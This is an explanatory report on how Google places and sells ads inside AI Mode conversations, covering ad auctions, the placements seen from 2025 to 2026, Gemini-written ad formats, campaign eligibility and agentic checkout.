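# Ads and Checkout in Google's AI Mode

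## Google's search ads, AI Mode and the February 2026 announcements

AI Mode is a part of Google Search where a Gemini language model, made by Google, answers in prose and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google opened it to everyone in the United States in May 2025, but few people saw ads in it for months afterwards. In February 2026, executives of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that Google was testing ads below the answers. A week later, Google announced a new paid listing for shops and began letting American shoppers buy from Etsy and Wayfair without leaving the conversation.

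Search advertising is Alphabet's largest business. In the last quarter of 2025, "Search and other", the revenue line that includes it, made up $63.1 billion of Alphabet's $113.8 billion total revenue, according to the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Google usually earns that money when somebody clicks on an ad, and people have less reason to click on anything when the page has already answered their question. In October 2026, Alphabet named lower earnings from AI Mode as one reason search revenue was growing more slowly, as Southern reported in *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026).

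### How Google sells a place on the results page

An advertiser traditionally starts by choosing keywords, the search terms beside which it wants to appear, and setting a bid, the most it will pay for one click. Google then runs a new auction for every search, so the same search may produce different results the next time. Google's help page *The ad auction* uses the example of a search for "pizza delivery". The system finds every ad whose keywords match that phrase closely enough and removes the ineligible ones, such as ads aimed at another country. It gives each remaining ad a score called Ad Rank, removes those that fall below a minimum, and shows the rest in order of score.

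The highest bidder doesn't always get the best position, because Ad Rank combines the bid with the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to, the expected effect of extras such as a phone number, the strength of the competition, and the context of the search, including the person's location, device and the time. Google's help pages list these factors without giving their weights. Suppose Ad Rank were just the bid multiplied by a quality rating out of ten. A pizzeria that bids $4 and has a rating of 4 would score 16, while its neighbour, with a bid of $2.50 and a rating of 8, would score 20 and take the better position. The real calculation includes more factors, but Google also tells advertisers that a relevant ad can win a higher position at a lower price than a rival with a bigger bid.

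An advertiser's bid is the most it can be charged for a click, and the actual charge is often lower. As the gap in Ad Rank between two ads widens, the higher-ranked ad becomes more likely to win the position, but its advertiser may pay more per click for that certainty. Google runs separate auctions for different parts of the page, so one advertiser can win a place both at the top and lower down.

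Google's income from clicks is the number of clicks multiplied by the average price per click, and either can change. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks grew by 8% and the cost per click by 4%, according to Alphabet's filing, as Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Under this arrangement, Google earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, even if many people see it and it has a good position.

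### What AI Mode does with a question

A traditional search looks for pages that match the query more or less as typed, while AI Mode's model first writes a set of related searches and runs them at the same time. Google calls this "query fan-out". In Google's example for website owners, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages for these searches, and the model uses those pages to write one answer with links. Engineers call this second step grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation, because the model draws on the retrieved documents as well as its training.

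Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, has said that a single request can trigger tens, hundreds or even thousands of hidden searches, as Rijo notes in *Explaining AI Mode* (2026). Outsiders disagree about which retrieval system those searches use. Experiments that the agency DEJAN published in May 2025 suggested that AI Mode uses FastSearch. This system, revealed in US antitrust filings, is faster but returns lower-quality results. Google has not confirmed that AI Mode uses it.

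For shopping questions, AI Mode also draws on the Shopping Graph, Google's database of goods and sellers, which held more than 50 billion listings in late 2025. Its answers can therefore include prices, stock and reviews, sometimes in a comparison table, even if no advertiser has paid.

Users can ask follow-up questions in AI Mode, which Google introduced on 5 March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers. Google demonstrated it by asking how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat, and then what happens to the heart rate during deep sleep. Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* describes the model making a plan, searching, and changing the plan based on what it finds. When confidence in an answer is low, AI Mode shows a list of web results instead.

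AI Overviews, the other kind of generated text in Google Search, are easily confused with AI Mode. An AI Overview is a summary at the top of an ordinary results page, with the usual links below. Google adds one without the user asking when its systems determine that it would improve on the plain results, and often adds none. In AI Mode, which the user has normally chosen to open, the generated answer is the main content of the page. Google's *AI features and your website* notes that both may use fan-out but may run on different models and techniques, so the same question can produce different answers and links.

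The boundary between AI Overviews and AI Mode has become less clear. By February 2026 a user could go directly from an AI Overview into an AI Mode conversation, and in July Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google had recently combined the two into a single search experience. The Gemini app, Google's stand-alone chatbot, is a separate product. It shares some shopping features with AI Mode, but in February 2026 Google offered it without ads, through subscriptions and a free tier.

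### From the first ad tests to 11 February 2026

Ads reached AI Overviews first, on phones, in 2024. AI Mode's turn came almost as soon as the public could use it. On 20 May 2025 Google dropped the sign-up requirement for American users, as Reid announced in *AI in Search* (2025), and on the very next day Google (2025) told advertisers that it was starting to test ads there. The ads might appear "below and integrated into" the responses. Google's example was a person who asks how to build a website for a small business with little money, gets a step-by-step guide, and sees an ad for a website builder. (Rijo's explainer dates the announcement of testing to September 2025, four months too late.)

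Google made ad space in AI Mode available to campaigns that already gave its systems some freedom over where ads run, and advertisers could not buy a place there directly. The eligible types were Shopping campaigns; Performance Max campaigns, in which Google's models make most of the placement decisions; and search campaigns with "broad match", a setting that lets an ad appear for searches related to a keyword even when the wording differs. A business already running one of these could appear in AI Mode without changing anything.

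Little of the testing was visible over the summer. *Google expands ad placements in AI Mode results* (Oboh, 2025) reports that in August some advertisers received documents titled "Ads in AI Mode". The documents suggested that the rollout would speed up before the last quarter of the year, which includes the Christmas season.

In November, users began posting screenshots of ads in AI Mode. Greg Sterling saw ads for local heating and air-conditioning repair while using Google's experimental interface, and the search consultant Brodie Clark then saw ads for a similar query outside it. Clark said Google was showing ads in AI Mode "for the first time ever". Google corrected him the same day. A spokesperson told Engadget that the tests had been running for several months and that Google had no plans at that point to extend them to more users (*Google is testing ads in AI Mode*, 2025). Android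 Authority's *The inevitable has happened* (2025) carried a similar correction, which traced the test back to the May announcement.

More people were certainly noticing the ads by then, but only Google knew whether it was showing them more often, and by how much. Adegbola, in *Google Ads begin surfacing inside AI Mode as tests expand*, wrote that sightings had jumped and took this as a sign that the test was accelerating. The evidence was a handful of screenshots from people who look at search pages professionally, and once one of them has posted an ad, others go looking. *Google Ads Spotted in AI mode*, by the search monitoring company SISTRIX, found ads in only a very small percentage of AI Mode responses that month.

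Google had also begun to roll out what it called agentic checkout on 13 November 2025, in Search generally and in AI Mode, with Wayfair among the first merchants. A shopper chose an item and set a budget. When the price fell within that budget, Google offered to buy the item on the merchant's website with Google Pay, and did so only after the shopper confirmed. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, described the process in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (2025) and also wrote most of the later announcements.

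On 11 January 2026, to coincide with the National Retail Federation's trade show, Google announced Direct Offers and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026). Direct Offers is a pilot that lets a retailer show a special discount to a shopper in AI Mode who seems ready to buy. UCP, which Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, is an open standard through which software such as AI Mode can place an order with a shop's own systems. Pichai told the trade show that a buy button would come to AI Mode "soon". In *The AI platform shift and the opportunity ahead for retail* (2026), he stressed that the retailer would remain the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale.

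When Alphabet's executives spoke to investors on 4 February, Google had been publicly testing ads in AI Mode for more than eight months. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the company was "in the early stages of experimenting with AI Mode monetization". He cited tests of ads below the response as an example and said more was underway. He also mentioned Direct Offers and said checkout was still to come.

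Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, then asked how Google would raise its revenue to match if people increasingly got what they needed from Google's own page and less from the links that lead away from it. Schindler answered that AI Overviews and AI Mode were increasing the total number of searches, including commercial ones, and that Gemini had made it possible to place ads on long, complex queries that used to be hard to earn money from. Both points may well be true, but Schindler gave no figure for how much an AI Mode query earned compared with an ordinary one.

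Srinivasan's annual letter, *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, followed on 11 February. AI Mode already recommended products without payment, and Google was now testing a format, labelled "Sponsored", that shows retailers who sell those products. It was trying similar formats in other categories, such as travel. The letter also reported that checkout through UCP had begun to roll out. Shoppers in the United States could buy from Etsy and Wayfair inside AI Mode and the Gemini app, with Shopify, Target and Walmart to follow.

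Retail was a natural place to begin, since it had contributed more than any other sector to search revenue growth in the previous quarter. Srinivasan also cited a benefit to shoppers, saying that people in Google's research found AI Mode more helpful when they could easily compare a variety of brands and stores. A footnote attributes this to a US study of 4,773 people in late 2025 but doesn't give the questions or the size of the effect. The finding concerns variety, which unpaid listings could also provide.

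In February 2026, Google introduced the retailer format and began UCP checkout. It had already launched ads in AI Mode, Direct Offers and a first version of automated buying.

### The usage figures behind the announcements

On the same February call, Pichai gave investors figures to show that people were using Search differently. Queries in AI Mode were three times longer than traditional searches. Daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch. Nearly one query in six used voice or images.

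Google's *AI Mode U.S. Insights*, a usage report from May 2026, repeats the first figure, which is about query length, as an average and adds that both short and long queries were growing in number. Individual queries can be much shorter or longer than the average. Three times the length of "pizza delivery" is six words, while Google's example question for Direct Offers, about an easy-to-clean rug for a busy dining room, has 28. The figure also doesn't show that AI Mode makes people write longer queries, since they may simply take their complicated questions there and keep typing "pizza delivery" into the ordinary search box. Length matters to advertisers mainly because a longer question gives Google's systems more information for choosing an ad and is less likely to match a two-word keyword exactly.

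Doubled use per person is a better sign that people who try AI Mode find it useful, but Pichai did not give the starting level, so the increase could be from one query a day to two or from ten to twenty. Follow-up questions may account for part of the rise, if Google counts each one as a new query. According to the May report, follow-ups in the United States grew by more than 40% a month on average, which compounds to nearly threefold in a quarter.

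The one-in-six figure covers only how people entered their questions. More than five in six queries were typed, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the photographs were of things somebody wanted to buy.

All three figures are ratios, and Alphabet did not give the totals behind them. It did not say how many queries AI Mode handled or what share of all Google searches they made up. It also left out the number an investor would most want, the proportion of AI Mode answers that carried an ad. Google said in May 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about 14 billion a day. AI Mode had more than 75 million daily users around February 2026, according to Rijo. If each of them asked between two and ten questions a day, which is a guess, AI Mode handled roughly 1% to 6% of searches. At that size, even showing no ads in AI Mode would have been hard to detect in the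 quarter's results.

By 19 May 2026, AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users worldwide, and its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch, according to Mohan (2026) in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*. Over four quarters, that growth makes a more than sixteenfold increase. These are Google's own measurements, and PPC Land (2026) notes that the accompanying report drew on the company's internal search data and Google Trends. Pichai repeated the billion-user figure to investors on 22 July in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). A monthly count includes anyone who used AI Mode once in the month, so it is not comparable with the 75 million who used it on a given day in the winter. Because AI Overviews now lead directly into AI Mode, some of the billion may have arrived by asking a follow-up question, without choosing the tab.

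## Where ads appear in an AI Mode conversation

The first ads people noticed in AI Mode were below the answer. By November 2026, ads could also appear in the middle of the answer, in the panel that opens when someone clicks on a product, or after a follow-up question. Google announced some of these placements, but others became public only when people who monitor search pages professionally posted screenshots. A screenshot proves that Google showed an ad to one person on one day, but not how many other people saw it or whether Google kept the placement.

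| Placement | Position | Date | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads below the answer | After the generated text | May 2025 | Google announced a test |
| Retailer unit | Below unpaid product recommendations | February 2026 | Google announced a test |
| Sponsored Stores | In the product panel, above the unpaid list of shops | March 2026 | Screenshot |
| Highlighted Answers | On the answer's own list of recommendations | May 2026 | Google announced a test |
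| Conversational Discovery ads | In AI Mode; Google gave no exact position | May 2026 | Google announced a test |
| Carousel or single product ad | Between parts of the answer | August 2026 | Screenshots |
| Multiturn ads | With answers to follow-up questions | October 2026 | Google announced a US launch |

Nearly all of these ads carry the label "Sponsored". The unit in the product panel has the heading "Sponsored Stores", and Direct Offers, the pilot for special discounts, carried the label "Sponsored deal", according to PPC Land's *Sponsored stores and quick web results spotted inside Google AI Mode* (2026).

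### Below the answer

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Come To AI Mode & AI Overviews Desktop* reported that Google's first test covered phones and desktop computers in the United States only. The ads that Sterling and Clark found in November 2025 were at the bottom of the answers. MediaPost's *Google Begins Displaying Ads In 'AI Mode'* says they looked like the cards for unpaid links higher up, but with a sponsored tag. On an ordinary results page, users can hide the sponsored results after scrolling past them, but Engadget found no way to do that in AI Mode.

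A year later, AI Mode was showing more ads in this position, or at least more people were reporting them. In *Google AI Mode With Four Ads*, Barry Schwartz (2026), who edits the trade site Search Engine Roundtable, reported finding up to four under the answer to a single query. Rijo (2026) gives the earlier number as one to three in *Google AI Mode gains a fourth ad slot below some answers*. The answer with four ads was about search optimisation for AI, and the advertisers were HubSpot, Yext, Siteimprove and eintelligenceweb, which all sell marketing software or services. Schwartz wasn't sure that a fourth ad was new, because Google has officially allowed four on ordinary results pages since 2016. Google did not say how widely it was showing four.

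The ads may have been getting bigger too. In October, *Google Ads Sitelinks In AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) showed a screenshot of what looked like sitelinks, the extra links under an ad to particular pages of the advertiser's site. Sitelinks, which are common in ordinary search ads, take up space and give the user more places to click.

In the illustration with Srinivasan's letter, the retailer unit from February 2026 appears below the unpaid product recommendations. A shop therefore pays for the chance to sell a product that the answer has already recommended, whereas several later formats put a paid product into the answer itself.

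Google did not describe the travel version. The obvious equivalent would be a row of booking sites under a recommended hotel. Google gave no date for a full launch of either version, and it is unclear when the retail one first appeared in ordinary use. In May 2026 Sachin Patel posted a screenshot of cards that showed only a shop's name, logo and price, which fits Srinivasan's description well. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) published the screenshot but could not tell whether the format was new or one that Google had already announced.

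### Inside the answer

On 20 May 2026, at its annual event for advertisers, Google announced Highlighted Answers, which are ads that can appear within AI Mode's lists of recommendations. Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) gives the example of a list of the best language apps for an upcoming trip. Google promised that only "highly relevant, high-quality ads" would be eligible. It did not say whether the ad replaces one of the unpaid recommendations or makes the list longer.

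Five days later Juozas Kaziukenas, who writes about digital advertising, posted a screenshot of what looked like the same thing in use. In response to "I want to buy a new coffee maker", AI Mode explained how to choose one, citing publications such as the food site Serious Eats, and then listed some models. One was a paid listing. According to PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers*, it had a picture, name, price, star rating and shop like the others, but also a small "Sponsored" tag.

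Clark noticed ads among the unpaid results on the same day and called this Google's biggest step yet towards making money from AI Mode. Clark said sponsored results had previously appeared only at the end of the response. Ads were also appearing among the unpaid results on desktop by 28 June.

The coffee maker looked like a Highlighted Answer, but the screenshot isn't enough to confirm that. Google already mixes ads with unpaid results on ordinary results pages, a practice it calls dynamic ad placement, and Search Engine Roundtable suggested that the company may have extended this to AI Mode.

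Readers can recognise ads more easily in a separate block than in a mixed list, where only the label identifies them. Kaziukenas argued that an ad in the middle of a conversation affects how people read the answer, even if payment doesn't influence what the model recommends. That is plausible, but one screenshot of a coffee maker can't show how readers react, and the research on whether people notice the labels is about a different question.

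At the end of August, Clark found a carousel, a row of product cards, in the middle of an answer about bed sheets. *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Clark as saying that this was happening "for the first time". As with Clark's similar remark the previous November, this probably means the first time that Clark had seen it.

The bed-sheet answer opened with the difference between percale and sateen, two ways of weaving cotton. Next came a sponsored block, introduced as options in sateen, percale and bamboo, with five products priced from $261.75 to $330.00, three of them from The Company Store. The answer then resumed with a section of other people's views on bedding and ended with questions about whether the user slept hot, preferred a crisp or silky texture, and had a budget. PPC Land's *Google tests two shopping ad placements inside AI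 Mode results* (2026) gives the full sequence.

The line introducing the ads used terms explained in the paragraph above it, so the ads read as the next step of the explanation. Google did not announce this placement or comment on the screenshots. It has not said what determines whether a carousel appears in the middle of an answer or at the bottom, or how many products a carousel can hold.

### Ads that Gemini writes

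Conversational Discovery ads, which Google announced together with Highlighted Answers, change the wording of ads as well as their position. Advertisers supply the text of traditional search ads, but in this format a Gemini model builds the ad around the user's question and picks out the relevant product features. In Google's example, a person asks for low-maintenance ways to make the house smell like a fancy spa or a rainy forest. An ad for a scent diffuser might then mention a forest fragrance and how rarely the device needs refilling. Someone with a new baby might see an ad for the same diffuser that emphasises how quiet it is.

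In May 2026, Google was testing both formats on phones and desktop computers in the United States, according to Search Engine Land's *Google tests new conversational ad formats in AI Mode and Search* (2026). Google announced two other formats on the same day, AI-powered Shopping ads and a chat agent inside an ad, but intended them for Search more generally.

Highlighted Answers and Conversational Discovery ads both include what Google calls an "independent AI explainer". Gemini gathers and evaluates information about the product or service, and Google displays the resulting text beside the advertiser's material. The whole ad is labeled "Sponsored". Google says it added the explainer because an independent response "ensures transparency and builds trust".

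Google did not define "independent". The word most likely means that the advertiser neither writes nor approves the explainer, which would distinguish it from ordinary advertising copy. But the explainer is still part of an ad, and Google has a financial interest in people clicking on ads. Stronger evidence of independence would be an explainer that included a product's drawbacks, for instance that an espresso machine is noisy. Google's description of its AI-powered Shopping ads isn't encouraging, because the explainer Gemini writes for them resembles a sales pitch, "highlighting why your product may be the right choice".

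A second screenshot that Clark posted in August shows an example of text like this. The answer to a query about headphones included one sponsored product, a pair of Beats headphones from Temu for $134.63. Four generated bullet points under it covered noise cancellation, battery life (up to 22 hours with noise cancellation on and 40 with it off), the wireless chip, and pairing with Apple and Android devices. Below them was a statement that AI responses about ads are generated independently. PPC Land's description suggests that all four bullets were selling points. This is only one ad, and Google hasn't confirmed that the bullets were the explainer it announced in May.

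The same response ended with another sponsored block, for the Beats Studio Pro. Four shops offered it at prices from $198.99 to $348.72, so the highest price was about 75% above the lowest. The headphones from Temu cost less than any of these, but their listing had a different title and may have been for a different model. A shopper would have had to compare the titles closely to notice, and the bullet points didn't mention the difference.

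### The product panel and a search for golf shoes

When a user clicks a product in an AI Mode answer, a side panel opens with prices, sizes and a list of shops. On 25 March 2026, Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, searched for men's chinos from Gap, clicked a product and found a paid entry in the panel headed "Sponsored Stores". He had not seen one in AI Mode before, and described it in Search Engine Roundtable's *Sponsored Stores Spotted in AI Mode As Google Expands Ads* (2026).

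The entry appeared above the panel's unpaid list, "All stores", and contained only Gap, which was selling the chinos for $29.00, down from $59.95. The unpaid list also showed Gap at the same price. If Gap pays for clicks on the upper entry, it is paying for customers who could have reached the same offer through the free listing below. The upper position would be worth more for a product that many shops sell, because a rival might otherwise take it. Google had not announced the unit, and PPC Land could not determine whether shops get into it through their ordinary shopping campaigns or need something separate.

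Sponsored Stores appeared again on 12 November, when Gabe posted two screenshots of a conversation about FootJoy golf shoes. Rijo (2026) describes them in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*. The visible part of the answer described a waterproof leather upper and replaceable spikes. It ended with questions about whether the user needed men's or women's sizes, or a wide or extra-wide fit; whether they wanted spikeless shoes, or replaceable spikes for hilly or wet conditions; and whether they preferred the feel of a mesh sneaker, or waterproof leather.

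A block labelled "Sponsored" appeared directly beneath the questions and listed four products. Its heading was a full sentence in the same style as the answer above it, addressed to a person "exploring these walking models" and offering options "available from local retailers".

| Shoe | Price | Shop | Location on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's Hyperflex, previous season, size 11 | $139.99 (was $189.99) | DICK'S Sporting Goods | Fairless Hills |
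| Men's Flex 2025, size 11 W | $89.98 (was $109.99) | Golf Galaxy | Langhorne |
| Men's FJ Quantum, previous season | $119.95 (was $169.95) | Golf Headquarters | None |
| Men's Hyperflex, white, slate and blue | $139.95 (was $189.95) | Worldwide Golf Shops | None |

Fairless Hills and Langhorne are both in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The other two shops may also have had branches nearby, but their cards gave no location, so the heading was a shopper's only indication that they did.

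The choice of shoes is also odd because all four ads were for men's shoes, two of them in size 11, and the user had not yet had a chance to answer AI Mode's question about men's or women's sizes. The answer did not yet include a recommendation, so the ads were the closest thing to one at that point on the page.

AI Mode normally cites sources so that readers can check its answers. Here the source cards carried Google's name and logo and came from its own Shopping Graph. Their text was sales copy. One card for a shoe described "our softest foam" and promised comfort "round after round", wording that presumably came from the manufacturer. Clicking a card kept the user on Google and opened the product panel rather than a review or a shop's website, and the panel contained more ads (Sponsored Stores).

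Another analyst counted four ad placements in this one response. Two weeks earlier, Alphabet had told investors that it would bring ads in AI Mode to more users and more queries, and Gabe took the screenshots as evidence that Google was doing so. The screenshots are consistent with that, but Rijo points out that Sponsored Stores had been around since March, so at least that part of the page was not a reaction to the autumn's results.

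### After a follow-up question

Google can show ads at more than one point in an AI Mode conversation. Alphabet told investors in February that a significant portion of AI Mode queries led to a follow-up question, yet the ads people had been reporting came with the first answer. On 28 October 2026, Google said it was "launching" multiturn ads in the United States, which can appear with later answers too. It had called most of the earlier formats tests. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, gives the example of a user who searches for a laptop, then asks AI Mode to narrow the choice to models under $1,000, and sees ads with the second answer as well.

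Google now states on its help page that when a search or conversation has "commercial relevance", ads can appear "within or alongside" the generated responses, including across follow-up questions, in sections labelled "Sponsored". *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the passage. The wording is broad enough to cover almost every position described above, including those Google never announced separately.

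Schwartz tried the new ads on 6 November and published the result in *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* (Schwartz, 2026). Schwartz first asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode named five phones from Samsung, Apple, Google and Motorola, compared them in a table, and asked whether the user had an iPhone or an Android phone. A "Sponsored" block appeared below the usual warning that AI can make mistakes, with the heading "You might consider these related products:". The block showed three versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8 and a 2025 Motorola Razr+, which wasn't one of the five phones in the answer. It included no phones from Apple or Google.

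The reply was "i love iphones, does the duo need a case?" (the Duo is Apple's foldable). AI Mode strongly recommended a case, listed two of Apple's own at $79 and $129, and named dbrand and Spigen as makers of tougher ones. A second sponsored block followed with four more products. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* that one was a $45.99 case from Vyrloom, a brand the answer had not mentioned.

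The two blocks show why an advertiser would want to appear later in a conversation. At the start, Google was choosing ads for someone who might buy any foldable phone. One reply later, it knew which phone the user liked and that they were thinking about a case, and the ads had changed from phones to cases. Schwartz also saw ads on the third and fourth follow-up questions. At four products a block, a conversation of that length could easily contain more than a dozen ads.

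This was one person's session, in a browser that wasn't signed in to a Google account. On 19 November the news aggregator PPC News Feed called multiturn ads "fully operational in the U.S.", but its only evidence was Schwartz's report. Google has published nothing on how often the ads appear, and it doesn't tell advertisers which turn of a conversation their ads ran in.

The analytics company Similarweb estimated in August that ads appeared on nearly 30% of eligible queries across AI Mode. PPC Land, which reported the figure, warns that other companies' measurements differ sharply. The share of all queries must be lower, because many aren't eligible for ads.

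### Countries, subjects and the Gemini app

For almost a year and a half after the first test, Google officially offered ads in AI Mode only in the United States. On 28 October 2026, the day it launched multiturn ads in the United States only, Google announced that it was extending ads in AI Mode to Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. It planned to add others, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, before the end of the year.

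Google had already added ads to AI Overviews in the same ten countries, plus Indonesia, in December 2025, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode*. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews* specifies that those ads run in English, which probably explains much of the list. Brazil and Mexico will test whether Google is ready to run such ads in Portuguese and Spanish.

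The eleven countries are a small part of the more than 200 countries and territories where AI Mode was available by October 2025, but they account for a much larger share of the population. They include the United States and India, which Google named in 2025 as two of its biggest markets.

Whether ads appear also depends on the subject of the conversation. In AI Overviews, Google shows no ads on sensitive subjects such as alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics. In AI Mode, it has begun to relax the limit on healthcare. Google confirmed a small test of healthcare ads in the United States in June 2026, according to PPC Land.

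The Gemini app still had no ads in February 2026. It had grown from 650 million to 750 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, but only about a third as fast as in the quarter before. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* quotes Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, who suggested that, given this slowdown, Google may have hoped the absence of ads would make the app more attractive than ChatGPT. The policy may have changed by December 2026, but Google's October announcement doesn't settle this because it covered AI Mode and not the Gemini app.

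## How Google picks an ad for a long question

Google fills the ad space in AI Mode from ordinary Google Ads campaigns. Its systems check which campaigns are eligible, infer what the person might want to buy, run an auction, and assemble the ad. Google has published its eligibility rules and a fair amount about how it matches ads to questions, but it has not explained how the auction treats a conversation.

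### Which campaigns qualify

A search campaign's eligibility depends on how loosely the advertiser lets Google interpret its keywords. An exact match keyword covers searches with the same meaning as the keyword, and a phrase match keyword covers searches that include that meaning. In the first AI Mode test, in May 2025, Google admitted search campaigns only if they used broad match, which is looser than both.

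Google counted AI Max, a set of optional features for search campaigns, as a form of broad match. AI Max treats exact and phrase match keywords as broad match, and it can also match an ad to a search without a keyword. Google says that for this it uses the advertiser's existing ads and the web pages they lead to.

Google's Ads Liaison, Ginny Marvin, said after the company's May 2026 event that advertisers can appear in AI Mode with broad match and don't need AI Max, according to Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads*. Many advertisers had assumed that AI Max was required.

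Exact and phrase match keywords followed in the autumn. In early September, Anthony Higman, who runs the advertising firm ADSQUIRE, noticed that ads from campaigns using only these keywords were appearing in AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Tests Serving Search Ads With Restrictive Match Types* (2026) reports that Marvin called it "a small experiment" for cases of "explicit and direct user intent". Higman correctly thought the change was bigger. Schwartz reports in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews* (2026) that Google added the change to a help page on 28 October and later confirmed that it was live.

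| Campaign | What Google matches to the question | Questions it can match in AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search, exact or phrase match | The advertiser's keywords | Those with direct commercial intent |
| Search, broad match | Keywords and related searches | Direct and exploratory |
| Search with AI Max | Keywords, existing ads and web pages | Direct and exploratory |
| Shopping | The product feed | Direct and exploratory |
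| Performance Max | Whatever the advertiser supplies, including a product feed | Direct and exploratory |

Google's example of direct commercial intent is "pool vacuum cleaners". Exact and phrase match keywords still don't qualify for what the help page calls "contextual matching on broader exploratory questions". Many questions fall between direct commercial intent and broad exploration. For example, "Which foldable phone should I get" names a type of product but is a request for advice, and it's unclear from Google's single example whether a phone shop's exact match keyword could match it.

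In September, Marvin recommended AI Max and Performance Max to advertisers who wanted access to the newest formats, such as Highlighted Answers. PPC Land took this to mean that ordinary keyword campaigns could not use those formats.

### Matching without a keyword

Shopping campaigns have always relied on product feeds instead of keywords. A shop uploads its feed, and Google compares the products in it with the search. A standard Shopping ad also takes its title, price and picture from the feed, so a mistake there can affect whether the ad appears and what it contains.

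Google advises shops to keep descriptions, prices, promotions, delivery terms and return policies up to date and to supply plenty of varied images. In 2025 it told advertisers that "feed hygiene is critical" for AI Mode, according to The Keyword's *Google pitches keywordless ads in AI Mode ahead of Q4 launch*. For the question about an easy-to-clean rug for a busy dining room, a feed that describes a rug only as "polypropylene, 8 x 10, grey" gives Google little reason to choose it. Google can match the rug to the question much more easily if the shop adds that the rug is washable and resists stains.

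A long question is harder to match to an ad than a short one. Advertisers are unlikely to have chosen it as a keyword, and few people will have typed the same words before, so Google has less direct evidence of which ads people click after asking it. The person may also describe a problem without naming a product. Individual words can mislead too. Google's help page on AI Overviews uses the question "why is my pool green and how do I clean it", and a system that looked only for "pool" and "green" might show an ad for billiard tables.

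But once a model can interpret the whole sentence, the extra words become useful. Someone who types "rug" could want any size, material or price. The longer question rules out a delicate white wool rug and suggests the buyer has children, pets or frequent guests. Fewer products suit that buyer, so a shop that sells one of them has more reason to bid for the click.

Google requires an ad inside an AI Overview to be relevant to both the question and the answer. In Google's pool example, the person wants to know what went wrong and how to fix it, so the question isn't directly commercial. The AI Overview suggests testing the water and clearing out debris, perhaps with a vacuum. Google's systems detect from the question and the answer that the person might buy something, and they look for ads for "pool vacuum cleaners".

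The generated answer therefore helps determine which businesses can advertise beside it. If the answer had recommended chlorine without mentioning a vacuum, a vacuum seller's ad would have been a weaker match. The example comes from a page that covered only AI Overviews in July 2026. The October revision added AI Mode and still referred to pool vacuums and contextual matching, so AI Mode probably works in much the same way.

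In February 2026, Schindler said Gemini's ability to infer intent had helped Google sell ads on long searches that were "previously challenging to monetize". Alphabet told investors that Google had used Gemini to improve its understanding of queries almost every month for two years, and that these updates had improved matching and ranking and reduced the number of irrelevant ads. Schindler did not say how many more long searches now carried ads.

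The advertising data company Adthena analysed 29.1 million queries and reported in April 2026 that more than 60% of ad appearances in AI Overviews were on searches of three or four words, according to PPC Land. This is consistent with Schindler's account, because Google could be placing more ads on long searches than before even if most still appear on short ones. The analysis covered AI Overviews rather than AI Mode, where people tend to ask longer questions.

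### The auction and the finished ad

Several of an advertiser's ad groups may suit the same question. In ordinary search, Google normally gives priority to a keyword identical to the search. According to Google's help text, quoted by PPC Land, a search in AI Mode may not count as identical to any keyword, in which case Google uses its models to choose the group that best fits the person's overall intent. The ad that enters the auction may therefore come from a group the advertiser intended for other searches.

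Google uses the same auction for ads above and below an AI Overview as it does for ads in ordinary search. An ad inside an AI Overview has to win the auction and be relevant to the answer. Google says only that it uses "existing signals and systems" to decide whether an ad goes above, below or inside.

Google hasn't explained how it picks ads over the course of a conversation. The simplest guess is that it runs a new auction for every turn, as it does for every ordinary search, and adds the earlier turns to the context. It also hasn't said whether an ad that the user ignored on the first turn is less likely to appear on the second, or whether an advertiser can expect to pay more once the user has narrowed down the choice.

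Ad Rank depends partly on the quality of the ad, but a Conversational Discovery ad has no fixed wording to assess because Gemini writes it. Google could write an ad for every eligible advertiser and score the results, which would take a lot of computing, or it could estimate the quality beforehand and write only the winner's ad. Google has not said which it does.

Advertisers have some influence over the wording. Google has announced a tool called AI Brief, which will let them give AI Max instructions such as "never mention prices" and preview sample ads and searches. But if an advertiser using AI Max lets Google choose which page of its website an ad leads to, Google ignores "pinning", a setting that fixes a headline or description in place.

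### The foldable-phone session

Schwartz's conversation with AI Mode on 6 November is the most detailed public example of ads changing between turns. The opening question, "which foldable phone should I get", included no brand or budget, and the ads varied accordingly, from the Motorola Razr+ at $599.99 to a Samsung Galaxy Z Fold 8 with a terabyte of storage at $2,199.99. The Motorola wasn't in AI Mode's answer, so Google can't simply have looked for sellers of the recommended phones. Schwartz's browser was signed out, so the ads are also less likely to have reflected the history of a personal account.

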